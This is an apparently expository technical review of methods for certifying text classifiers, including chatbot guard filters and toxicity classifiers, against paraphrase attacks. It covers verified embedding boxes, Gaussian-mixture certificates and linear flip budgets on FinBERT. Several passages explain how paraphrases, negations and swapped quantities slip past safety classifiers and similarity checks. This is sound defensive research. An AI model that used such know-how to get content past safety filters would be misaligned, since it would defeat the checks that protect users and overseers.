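Casadio and colleagues built two filters that could stand in front of a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. It uses R-U-A-Robot, a collection of 6,800 questions and remarks, half of which call for the chatbot to identify itself. The other recognises medical queries and uses a collection of 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical. For each sentence that a filter should catch, the procedure has five steps:

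1. Write rewordings. Simple programs add typos or repeat, delete and reorder words, and language models rephrase the whole sentence.
2. Pass the original and its rewordings through an encoder and represent each as a vector of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains these vectors. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value to the largest.
4. Train a small classifier on the box, by repeatedly searching it for the point with the worst answer and correcting the answer there.
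5. Run a verifier to check that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The tightest convex shape around the vectors is their convex hull, but the time to construct it grows roughly as $n^{m/2}$ for $n$ points in $m$ dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions, that is on the order of $10^{18}$ steps. A box takes almost no time to construct, but it has $2^{30}$ corners, about a billion, and most are far from any of the 17 points. *ANTONIO* (2023) introduced a software tool that removes some of the empty space in the box by rotating it to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

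*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the regions belonging to one class are approximately convex in many kinds of network, including text models. This is some evidence for using a convex shape to fill in the space between known sentences, but it doesn't support including the extra space in a box's corners.

The verifier in step 5 checks the classifier but not the encoder. The classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, so the problem is small enough for existing tools. Ladner and colleagues include boxes of this kind in the verification competition as a benchmark called safeNLP.

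### Verified but empty, or useful but unverified

Casadio and colleagues judge a set of regions by two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier succeeds. Generalisability is the share of unseen rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. The table compares boxes with cubes (norm balls in the maximum norm) centred on each sentence. The classifier had ordinary training, and the verifier was ERAN, an incomplete tool based on bound propagation.

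| Region | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around one sentence's rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box for the whole class, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

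The small cubes almost always pass, but those for medical queries contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Making a cube ten times wider multiplies its volume by $10^{30}$, and the proofs then mostly fail. Boxes do better because they are wide only in the directions that rewording moves the embedding. The medical boxes contain about as many rewordings as the wide cubes and pass ten times as often, although their average volume is 200 times as large.

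Using a more precise verifier and training on the boxes both increase the share of boxes that can be verified. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 11.69% of the boxes for robot questions and 61.57% of those for medical queries. After training on boxes, these figures rose to 45.12% and 82.24%, and α,β-CROWN reached 88.41% on the medical boxes. Simply adding the rewordings to the training data lowered the medical figure to 38.22%.

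The generalisability figures count rewordings inside any box, whether or not the verifier succeeded on that box, so 47.67% is not the share of rewordings with a certificate. For robot questions, the test rewordings are all small edits, such as "Are yovu a robot?", so they provide little evidence about rewordings that share no words with the original.

A second round of experiments used full rephrasings by Vicuna, an open chatbot, and counted only verified boxes. For the best classifiers, these boxes contained 21.65% of the reworded robot questions and 70.6% of the reworded medical queries. But the test rewordings appear to be the same ones used to draw the boxes. If so, the share of rewordings inside verified boxes should be close to the share of boxes verified, because a box always contains the points used to draw it. The shares were close, as the verifier succeeded on 21.89% of the robot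 boxes and 73.47% of the medical boxes. These results therefore don't show how many new paraphrases the boxes would capture.

Verifiability also doesn't penalize false alarms. The procedure draws boxes only around sentences that the filter should catch, so a classifier that flags everything would pass every check. Training on boxes pushes classifiers toward flagging everything. With the largest encoder, it raised the share of robot questions caught from 87.29% to 99.80%, but lowered precision (the share of flagged sentences that are really robot questions) from 96.74% to 60.18%.

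### Wrong meanings inside a verified box

A verified box may contain a sentence that should get a different answer, in which case the proof guarantees that the classifier gets that sentence wrong. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which Vicuna rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence doesn't ask whether the chatbot is a machine. If its embedding helps define the box, training and verification both treat the sentence as though it did.

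The embedding error measures this problem as the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. The highest value was 0.09%, or 3 boxes out of 3,400, and no medical box contained a wrong-class sentence. The error counts seem to include only boxes that passed verification, because they change with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same. If so, the highest error rate would be 3 of about 744 verified boxes, or 0.4%, which is still low.

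Some of these errors come from the labels. The robot collection labels the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as negative because it is ungrammatical, yet a program that reorders words could easily produce it from a genuine robot question. The measure also counts only wrong-class sentences that someone has collected and embedded. A low embedding error is evidence that such sentences are rare in the boxes, but it doesn't bound their number.

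The rewordings are less reliable than the low error suggests. Vicuna, for example, turned "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", and "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Two people checked 290 of the rewordings. For Vicuna's versions of robot questions, one judged that 78% kept the right label and the other 70%. For medical queries, the figures were 88% and 74%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had changed.

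The chatbot will needlessly refuse any harmless question that falls inside a verified box for dangerous questions, and the filter will provably let through any dangerous question that falls inside a verified box for safe ones.

### An exact test for the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to safety classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Their regions enclose 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, so each region stands for a kind of harm rather than one sentence.

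They draw the regions in the last hidden layer, where a single vector $h$ represents the whole text. The readout computes a score $s=w\cdot h+b$, and a sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The classifier flags the text as harmful if this number exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose a box allows coordinate $i$ to run from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The product $w_ih_i$ is smallest at $l_i$ if $w_i$ is positive and at $u_i$ if $w_i$ is negative. A box permits every combination of coordinates, so all the products can take their smallest values together. The lowest score in the box is therefore

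$$s_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b.$$

The sigmoid increases with the score, so the classifier flags every point in the box exactly when $\sigma(s_{\min})>\tau$. This works like picking the worst word at each position for a bag-of-words classifier, except that we pick the worst value of each coordinate. Apart from rounding error, the test is sound and complete for the box, and it takes one pass through the coordinates.

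With $w=(1,-2)$, $b=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, a positive score means harmful. Over the box $[1,2]\times[-1,0]$, the smallest values of $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ are 1 and 0, so the lowest score is $1+0+0.5=1.5$ and the box passes. Extending the box to $[1,2]\times[-1,1]$ lowers the smallest value of $w_2x_2$ to $-2$, so the lowest score is $1-2+0.5=-0.5$ and the box fails.

A box can fail the test at a point where there is no text. Suppose the larger box encloses three toxic texts with vectors $(1,-1)$, $(1.5,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Their scores are 3.5, 2 and 0.5, so the classifier flags all three. The lowest score in the box occurs at the corner $(1,1)$, where there is no text. The three vectors lie on a straight line, so a box rotated to follow that line would shrink to a segment. The lowest score on the segment is 0.5, so it would pass. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason. Rotating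 the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the test stays exact.

With a linear readout, the convex hull of the embedded texts is an even tighter option than a box, which can only add empty space to the hull. A linear score over a convex hull is always lowest at one of the points that define the hull. One can therefore certify the hull of 10,000 texts without constructing it, by classifying each text and checking that they all pass.

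### Why every set of boxes failed

All the configurations that Kezins and colleagues tested failed. For each classifier, the single box around all the toxic texts contained a point classified as harmless. The researchers also grouped the texts into clusters and drew a box around each cluster, but the results show only that at least one box in each set contained such a point. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught all 100 toxic texts in a separate test set did not change any outcome.

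The single boxes were certain to fail. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts had outputs below both thresholds, as low as 0.002 for GPT-2, 0.003 for Llama and 0.070 for BERT, and any region that includes such a text must fail. The classifiers do make real mistakes on these texts, as Kezins and colleagues point out, but running the classifiers on the texts was enough to find them. The outcome was less predictable for clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave unusual texts out of every cluster.

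To see how well the regions represent toxic text in general, they rebuilt the regions from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on 100 other toxic texts and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new toxic texts, but its precision was only 56%, so at least 44 of the harmless texts were also inside. A certificate for this box would have proved that the classifier flags dozens of harmless texts, so failure to certify the box is not in itself a fault. Clustering raised the precision to about 65% but captured only about 61% of the toxic texts.

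Llama's single box had a precision of 89% but contained only 23% of the new toxic texts, and clustering raised this to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to Llama spreading harmful texts over a wide area. Llama's number of dimensions probably explains much of the low figure. On any one coordinate, a new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 similar texts, because it would have to be the highest or the lowest. If the coordinates were independent, a box would contain about 86% of new texts with 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and about 44% with Llama's 4,096.

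### Gaussian mixtures

The second kind of region has no hard edge. Kezins and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to the toxic texts, which describes them as a few overlapping clouds. If cloud $c$ has weight $\pi_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, the scores of points drawn from it follow a normal distribution. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is then

$$\sum_c\pi_c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+b-t}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_c w}}\right),\qquad t=\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

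where $t$ is the score at which the sigmoid equals the threshold. For one cloud with a mean score of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and $t=0$, the share is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%.

The table gives this share at the threshold that best balances missed toxic texts against false alarms. The last column gives the share of 100 toxic test texts that each classifier flagged at that threshold.

| Classifier | Threshold | Share of the mixture flagged | Toxic test texts flagged |
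|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% |

Both columns draw on ToxiGen, so they should roughly agree if the mixtures describe toxic texts well. They agree for GPT-2, but the gaps for Llama and BERT are too large to be due to chance. Llama's mixture leaves out correlations between coordinates, because 10,000 texts are too few to estimate them reliably in so many dimensions. This may distort the spread of the scores. Counting how many of the 10,000 toxic texts each classifier flags would be more informative than the fitted share.

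BERT's mixture has a single cloud, so a share of 55% means that its mean score is only 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raises the share to 100% after rounding. But the classifier would still miss one of the texts used to fit the mixture, which had an output of 0.070, and it would now flag 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

Kezins and colleagues call these shares probabilistic certificates, but unlike the guarantees from randomised smoothing, the shares don't prove that the classifier's answer is constant over any set. They are averages over random draws from the fitted mixture, whereas an adversary would search for texts that evade the classifier.

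### Failing points without texts, and texts outside the region

When a box fails the test but all the known texts inside it pass, we don't know whether any other real text inside it would fail. The worst corner of a box takes an extreme value in every coordinate at once, which real texts hardly ever do. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover a text from a failing point, and call doing so fundamentally impossible.

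When a point comes from a real text, that text can sometimes be recovered. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts produce different hidden states in transformer language models, and they reconstruct the exact text from those states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem using the hidden states at every position in the text, whereas each point in a last-layer region is a single vector. Neither result helps with a corner of the region that no text produces, because there is no text to recover.

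Conversely, the certificate for a box that passes gives no information about paraphrases whose embeddings lie outside the box. More than half of the lightly edited robot questions fell outside their boxes, and so did 77% of new toxic texts for Llama. Kezins and colleagues add that kinds of harm missing from the original texts, such as privacy violations, have no region.

A verified box certifies a classifier against rewordings only if one can prove that the encoder maps every allowed rewording into the box. CISS can do something similar for synonym swaps because a list defines the allowed texts and its encoder is shallow. Free paraphrases have no such list, though Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use a distance limit in a second embedding instead. Without a proof about the encoder, the guarantee applies to vectors and not to the inputs people supply, as with the tube around an image's path in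 CLIP.

### Encoders that ignore meaning

If an encoder mapped every text to the same vector, every box would shrink to that vector. Verifiability and generalisability would both be 100% as long as the classifier gave the vector the desired class. The third measure, embedding error, would reveal the problem, because every box would also contain every sentence of the wrong class. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* guards against such encoders by requiring changes of meaning to move the embedding further than harmless edits do. This condition held for only 20–30% of short queries but 98–100% of long paragraphs.

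Real encoders can have a milder form of this fault, especially with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. For one of the eight, the headline's similarity was 0.94 to its negation and 0.82 to the paraphrase. If the embeddings have length one, the distances are about 0.35 and 0.60, so any ball centred on the headline that contains the paraphrase also contains the negation.

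Even among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer than the paraphrase about 23% of the time. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) attributes the pattern to word overlap, since embeddings partly reflect which words a text contains. In the study's small test sets, reversed sentences shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full rewrites shared about 6%. When Frias compared sentences with equal overlap, reversals moved the embedding further than faithful rewordings in 29 of 36 comparisons, so the effect mostly disappeared.

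So embeddings do carry information about negation, but other differences often outweigh it. Cao made encoders more sensitive to negation just by giving more weight to some coordinates. This favours boxes over balls, because a box can be narrow in the directions that separate opposites and wide in the others. But the box will be narrow in those directions only if all the rewordings used to draw it keep the original meaning.

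Casadio and colleagues try to ensure this by discarding rewordings whose similarity to the original is 0.6 or less. Frias tested a deployed check that used the same cut-off, with a different encoder, to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", phrases with a similarity of 0.96.

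## How far can a paraphrase move a classifier in a linear approximation?

The boxes in the previous section rely on one embedding both to mark out which texts count as rewordings and to compute the classifier's answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use two: the target embedding $e_M(x)$ for the classifier, and the reference embedding $e_P(x)$, a vector of length one, for judging paraphrases. With a semantic budget of $\eta$, a text $x'$ counts as a paraphrase if

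$$\|e_P(x')-e_P(x)\|_2\le\eta,$$

For vectors of length one, this is the same as requiring a cosine similarity of at least $1-\eta^2/2$, so a budget of $\eta=0.5$ allows similarities as low as 0.875.

The adversary wants a text within the budget whose target embedding has moved far enough to change the answer. The attack on FinBERT described earlier generated paraphrases and tried them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead use derivatives to calculate how far the target embedding could move.

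Derivatives need something that varies continuously, and text doesn't. They therefore assume that $q$ numbers, collected in a vector $u$, can describe small rewordings of $x$, with $u=0$ for the original. One of these numbers might measure how far a word has moved from "rose" towards "increased". Both embeddings must change smoothly with $u$. Their Jacobians at $u=0$ are $J_M$ for the target and $J_P$ for the reference, so a small $u$ moves the target embedding by about $J_Mu$ and the reference embedding by about $J_Pu$. The squared lengths of these movements are

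$$u^\top A u\quad\text{and}\quad u^\top B u,\qquad\text{where } A=J_M^\top J_M,\quad B=J_P^\top J_P.$$

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies a similar first-order expansion to language models. It takes two prompts with the same meaning and relates the change in a word's log-probability to the difference between the prompts' internal representations. This method requires knowing both prompts, whereas the aim here is to find the worst rewording.

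### The most movement for a given budget

The adversary's problem is to maximise $u^\top Au$ while keeping $u^\top Bu\le\eta^2$. Suppose for now that $B$ has an inverse. Substituting $z=B^{1/2}u$ turns the constraint into $\|z\|_2\le\eta$, an ordinary ball, and the movement of the target embedding into $J_MB^{-1/2}z$. The furthest that this matrix can send a vector of length $\eta$ is

$$\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*},\qquad \lambda^*=\max_{u\ne0}\frac{u^\top Au}{u^\top Bu}.$$

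The number $\lambda^*$ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair $(A,B)$, meaning the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au=\lambda Bu$ has a nonzero solution $u$. Measuring $u$ in different units changes both matrices in the same way, so $\lambda^*$ stays the same.

Vision researchers have used the same kind of ratio. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that maximises and minimises this ratio to find the image changes on which two models' sensitivities differ most, and extends the method to larger groups of models. Because pixels vary continuously, adding the computed change to an image gives another image.

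Moving the target embedding isn't enough to change the answer, because the movement must be towards the decision boundary. Scale the readout so that $w$ has length one. The margin $\gamma=|w^\top e_M(x)+b|$ is then the distance from the embedding to the boundary. A small $u$ changes the score by $a^\top u$, where $a=J_M^\top w$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change:

$$|a^\top u|=\big|(B^{-1/2}a)^\top(B^{1/2}u)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{a^\top B^{-1}a}\,\sqrt{u^\top Bu}\ \le\ \eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w},$$

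$$\Sigma_w=w^\top J_M B^{-1}J_M^\top w.$$

The limit is attainable, by moving in the direction $B^{-1}a$ or its opposite. In the linear model, the adversary can therefore flip the answer exactly when

$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}>\gamma.$$

The flip budget is $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari write as $Z_w$. It has the same form as the certified radius of a linear classifier, with $\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ as the dual norm and length measured in the reference embedding.

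$\Sigma_w$ can never exceed $\lambda^*$, because $\Sigma_w$ measures only the part of the target's movement that lies along $w$, while $\lambda^*$ measures all of it. So if $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}\le\gamma$, no flip is possible in the linear model, whatever the direction of the readout. This test is more cautious than necessary when the embedding moves most easily in directions that hardly affect the score.

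### A longer route that costs less

Take two rewording directions, with

$$J_M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad J_P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad w=(0.8,\,0.6),\quad \gamma=0.5,$$

and a positive score. The target embedding responds equally to both directions, but the reference embedding responds to the second only a fifth as strongly. Then $A$ is the identity, $B$ has 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal, and $B^{-1}$ has 1 and 25. This gives $\lambda^*=25$ and

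$$\Sigma_w=0.8^2\times1+0.6^2\times25=9.64.$$

The flip budget is $0.5/\sqrt{9.64}\approx0.161$, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.987. The table compares three ways of reaching the boundary.

| Route | Change $u$ | Distance moved by the target embedding | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly opposite to $w$ | $(-0.40,\ -0.30)$ | 0.50 | 0.404 |
| Second direction only | $(0,\ -0.83)$ | 0.83 | 0.167 |
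| Cheapest route | $(-0.04,\ -0.78)$ | 0.78 | 0.161 |

The first route is the shortest in the target embedding, and its length is the ordinary margin. The route that uses the least budget is more than 1.5 times as long, but it uses only 40% of the budget because it runs almost entirely in the direction that barely changes the reference embedding.

The worst-direction test gives a budget of $0.5/\sqrt{25}=0.1$. Using all of it in the second direction moves the target embedding by 0.5, the full length of the margin. But only a fraction 0.6 of that movement is along $w$, so the score falls by 0.3 and the answer stays the same. For budgets between 0.1 and 0.161, no flip is possible in the linear model, but the worst-direction test cannot rule one out.

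A text with a smaller margin can have a larger flip budget. If another text has a margin of only 0.3, but both embeddings respond equally to every direction there, then $\Sigma_w=1$ and the flip budget is 0.3, nearly twice that of the first text.

### Directions that cost nothing

The formulas fail if a direction moves the target embedding but not the reference embedding. If the 0.2 in the example were zero, the second direction would use none of the budget, and the adversary could follow it to the boundary however small $\eta$ is. $B$ would have no inverse, and both $\lambda^*$ and $\Sigma_w$ would be infinite. In practice, the reference embedding might start to move once the adversary goes far enough in that direction, which would use some of the budget, but the linear approximation omits this. A direction that moves neither embedding is harmless, and we can drop it.

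Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest removing such directions or adding a small number $\nu$ to each diagonal entry of $B$, which makes $B$ positive definite. In their experiments, $\nu$ is a thousandth of the average diagonal entry. In the altered example, that makes $\nu=0.0005$ and $\lambda^*=2{,}000$. Making $\nu$ ten times smaller raises $\lambda^*$ to 20,000, so the result in this example depends entirely on an arbitrary choice of $\nu$. On real sentences, they found that the results were stable when they varied $\nu$ by a factor of ten in either direction.

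The flip budget also depends on the number of rewording directions considered. The reference embedding in their experiments has 384 coordinates and the target embedding has 768. With more than 384 independent directions, some combination of them must leave the reference embedding unchanged to first order, and it would probably move the target. A finite flip budget is therefore partly a result of considering few directions. Leaving aside the effect of $\nu$, adding a direction cannot lower $\Sigma_w$, because the adversary keeps all the earlier options. So a flip budget calculated from 32 directions does not cover a rewording that lies outside them.

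### The remainder

Real encoders are not linear, so the flip condition has an error. Write $e_M(u)$ for the target embedding at $u$, and let $r(\eta)$ be the largest error that the linear approximation makes in the score within the budget:

$$r(\eta)=\sup_{u^\top Bu\le\eta^2}\big|w^\top\big(e_M(u)-e_M(0)-J_Mu\big)\big|.$$

The remainder theorem gives one condition for each conclusion:

$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}>\gamma+r(\eta)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some } u \text{ flips the answer},$$

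$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}<\gamma-r(\eta)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{no } u \text{ flips the answer}.$$

If neither condition holds, the theorem leaves the question open. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that

$$r(\eta)\le\frac{C\eta^2}{2\beta},$$

where $C$ bounds the second derivative of the target embedding over the relevant region and $\beta$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. A small $\beta$ makes the bound worse because it allows the adversary to go a long way from $u=0$ at little cost, and the linear approximation is less accurate there.

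In the worked example, $\beta=0.04$. If $C$ were 1, the remainder would be at most $12.5\eta^2$, and the theorem would rule out a flip for budgets below about 0.111 instead of 0.161. If $C$ were 10, the limit would be about 0.052. This is the earlier curvature certificate with a different measure of distance, and it has the same weakness of requiring a proven value of $C$ for the whole network. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do not compute one for FinBERT.

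Without a computed bound on the remainder, the no-flip condition is a first-order estimate and not a certificate. The worst-direction test is called a certificate, but only for the linear model.

Even with a proven value of $C$, the error from linearizing the reference embedding would remain. The condition $u^\top Bu\le\eta^2$ only approximates the semantic budget. If the reference embedding moves less than its Jacobian predicts, some points that violate this condition are still within the true budget, and covering them would require a second bound, on the curvature of the reference embedding. The theorem also applies only to points that $u$ describes, which may include only some paraphrases or none.

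### Two ways to make text continuous

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) replaces each token with probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the network receives a weighted average of the table's vectors. An attack can adjust this average gradually by following gradients.

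Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use these soft tokens to compute the Jacobians. FinBERT and their reference encoder share a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so both can take the same probabilities as input. At each position, the original token starts with a logit of 20 and every other token with a logit of 0. The softmax of these logits gives the original token a probability of 99.994%. The vector $u$ shifts the logits along 32 directions drawn separately for each sentence.

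Soft tokens require no list of paraphrases, but the resulting directions hardly resemble paraphrasing. A mixture of "rose" and "increased" lies between two sensible sentences, whereas the directions in these experiments change the weights of thousands of unrelated tokens at once. Only the reference embedding limits how far the result can move from the original meaning. The number of positions is also fixed, so $u$ cannot represent a rewording that adds or removes tokens.

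The second method starts from real paraphrases, which the attack on FinBERT generates with a language model. After removing near-duplicates and paraphrases too far from the original, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari had a median of 35 per sentence and at most 40. Each paraphrase gets its own coordinate in $u$. The corresponding column of $J_M$ is the paraphrase's target embedding minus the original's, and $J_P$ contains the same differences for the reference embedding. Setting one coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0 gives that paraphrase's exact embeddings. Other values of $u$ give combinations, such as half of one paraphrase's change minus a third of another's.

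These combinations are linear by construction, so the second method has no curvature to bound. It is approximate because it assumes that a combination of paraphrases represents some other paraphrase. The embedding gap arises again here, now in two embedding spaces at once, because there may be no text whose two embeddings both match the combination.

### Tests on FinBERT

The experiments use sentences from the Financial Phrase Bank on which all human annotators agreed. FinBERT correctly classified 190 of 200 randomly chosen sentences. The reference encoder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder. FinBERT has three classes, so the score is the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. As with linear classifiers, that incorrect class may not be the easiest to reach.

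The first experiment compares the two sensitivities.

| | Soft tokens | Combinations of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 190 | 185 |
| Directions per sentence | 32 | Median of 35 |
| Median of $\lambda^*/\Sigma_w$ | About $10^{2.05}$, or 112 | About $10^{1.47}$, or 30 |
| Flip budget divided by worst-direction budget, median | About 11 | About 5 |

$\Sigma_w$ was below $\lambda^*$ every time. The theorem guarantees this, so it is mainly a check on the code. The ratios show that the worst-direction test is much too cautious for FinBERT. Its budgets are typically 5 to 11 times smaller than the linear model requires.

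Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correctly conclude that FinBERT's readout is far from the worst direction, but this doesn't show that it is unusually well placed. To first order, 32 rewording directions can move the target embedding in at most 32 of its 768 dimensions. For a readout pointing in a random direction, $\Sigma_w$ would therefore average at most $32/768$, or $1/24$, of $\lambda^*$, so ratios of 30 and 112 are not surprising.

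In the second experiment, they moved each sentence's soft tokens in the direction that the linear model predicts would let an adversary change the score with the smallest budget, then compared the actual change with the prediction. On average, the two agreed closely up to a budget of about 0.03. Beyond that, the actual change was smaller than predicted, because a soft token is an average of existing word vectors and cannot move outside the region they span. For a minority of sentences, the approximation failed at much smaller budgets.

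This range is short compared with real rewording. Every generated paraphrase had a reference distance of at least about 0.25, roughly eight times the limit of 0.03. The test also followed only one direction per sentence. The remainder is the largest error over all directions, so good agreement along one of them does not bound it.

The experiment also started from a blurred version of each sentence, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari lowered the original token's logit from 20 to 10, which leaves it with only about 42% of the weight. At 20, the linear approximation fails at budgets far below those of real paraphrases. For example, a token with a logit of 0 next to an original with a logit of 20 has a weight of about two parts in a billion. Linear extrapolation from the initial slope suggests that its logit would have to rise by about 240 million to give it half the weight, but a rise of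 20 is enough. The measured range of 0.03 therefore applies to the blurred version of each sentence, while the sensitivities in the table come from the sharp version, with the logit at 20.

The fifth experiment tests whether the flip budget predicts real flips. Using the combinations of paraphrases, it compares each sentence's predicted budget with the reference distance of the closest paraphrase that changed FinBERT's answer. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The predicted budget also separated sentences with a flip inside the median budget from the others with an AUC of 0.91. This means that a randomly chosen sentence with such a flip has a smaller predicted budget than a randomly chosen sentence without one about 91% of the time.

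The prediction ranks the sentences well, but the Jacobian already contains the target embeddings of the same paraphrases that the experiment checks for flips. Anyone who has those embeddings can apply the readout to them and see directly which paraphrases flip. A more useful test would calculate flip budgets from soft tokens, which need no paraphrases, and compare them with real flips. The experiment doesn't do this. It also doesn't report how well the ordinary margin ranks the sentences, so we can't tell how much the two Jacobians add.

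The sample size is also puzzling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari say the correlation covers sentences that flip, and they report 184 such sentences. Yet their search over all the paraphrases found flips for only about 39% of the 185 sentences. Flips beyond the largest budget in that search could explain the difference, but then nearly every sentence would flip at some budget.

For every sentence, the real flip needed a larger budget than the linear model predicted. The paper attributes this to the levelling-off seen with soft tokens, but in this experiment the result is almost automatic. Suppose a paraphrase at reference distance $d$ flips the answer to the closest rival. The linear model includes this paraphrase, with its exact embeddings, as one of its points, so it already allows a flip at budget $d$. Its predicted budget is the smallest over all combinations and therefore cannot be larger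 than $d$. Only the small addition $\nu$ or a flip to the third class could change this ordering.

So these results do not show that the predicted budget is a safe lower limit for other paraphrases. A new paraphrase might move the score in a way that no combination of the first 35 does, and flip the answer at a smaller distance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend the flip budget for ranking inputs by fragility, not for predicting the exact distance to a flip.

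### When the reference embedding is wrong

The ratio behind $\lambda^*$ can be large because the target embedding moves too much or because the reference embedding moves too little. In the worked example, suppose the second direction leads from "profit rose" to "profit fell". If the reference embedding barely moves, the change counts as a paraphrase and, by the formula, an easy attack. But the meaning has changed, so a different answer is correct. An adversary who maximises this ratio will tend to find directions in which the meaning changes but the reference embedding barely moves.

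Numbers are probably one weakness of the reference encoder. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an answer giving Alice a 20% stake should be embedded closer to the question than one giving her 5%. The encoder put the right answer closer 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the distances carry almost no information about whether the number fits, though it doesn't measure how far a changed number moves the embedding. In financial news, swapping this year's profit with last year's can turn good news into bad.

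Choosing a smaller budget may not help. Frias examined a deployed check that uses another encoder. The 15 faithful rewrites had similarity scores of 0.869 to 0.993 with their originals, while changes of meaning scored as high as 0.9997. Any budget small enough to exclude the closest of those changes would also exclude every faithful rewrite. The check did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and on altered quantities. A better encoder could reduce the problem. When Frias held word overlap constant, the best two of nine configurations distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90.

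For images, people can judge which model is at fault. Feather and colleagues took four simple models of early vision and scaled a pair of image changes until both were equally strong under a given model. For two of the models, people could easily see one change but not the other, which suggests that those models' sensitivities differ from human ones. The corresponding check for text would be to show people the worst rewording and ask whether it means the same as the original. But the worst $u$ is usually a blend of tokens or a combination of paraphrases, so there is no sentence to show them.

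The flip condition also does not detect the opposite fault, in which the meaning changes but the classifier's output stays the same. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, had language models select financial sentences and replace an indicator with its opposite, such as "profit" with "loss", leaving names and numbers unchanged. They report that the attack succeeded against FinBERT in 90.85% of eligible cases, with FinBERT often returning its original label. Some of the substitutions may not have reversed the correct label, but a few such cases could not explain so high a rate. A classifier that ignored these words would have a smaller $\Sigma_w$ and so a larger flip budget.

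## What can a finite set of tested paraphrases prove?

One paraphrase that stays within the semantic budget and changes the classifier's answer proves that the classifier is fragile at the original input. A search that finds no such paraphrase is a failed attack, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that it certifies only the texts it tested. To say anything about untested paraphrases, we need an assumption about where they come from or how the embeddings behave between the tested ones.

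### Certificates for a declared list

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* makes the list itself the threat model. The user declares a finite set $G(x)$ of harmless rewordings, and the method computes how far the encoder moves any of them:

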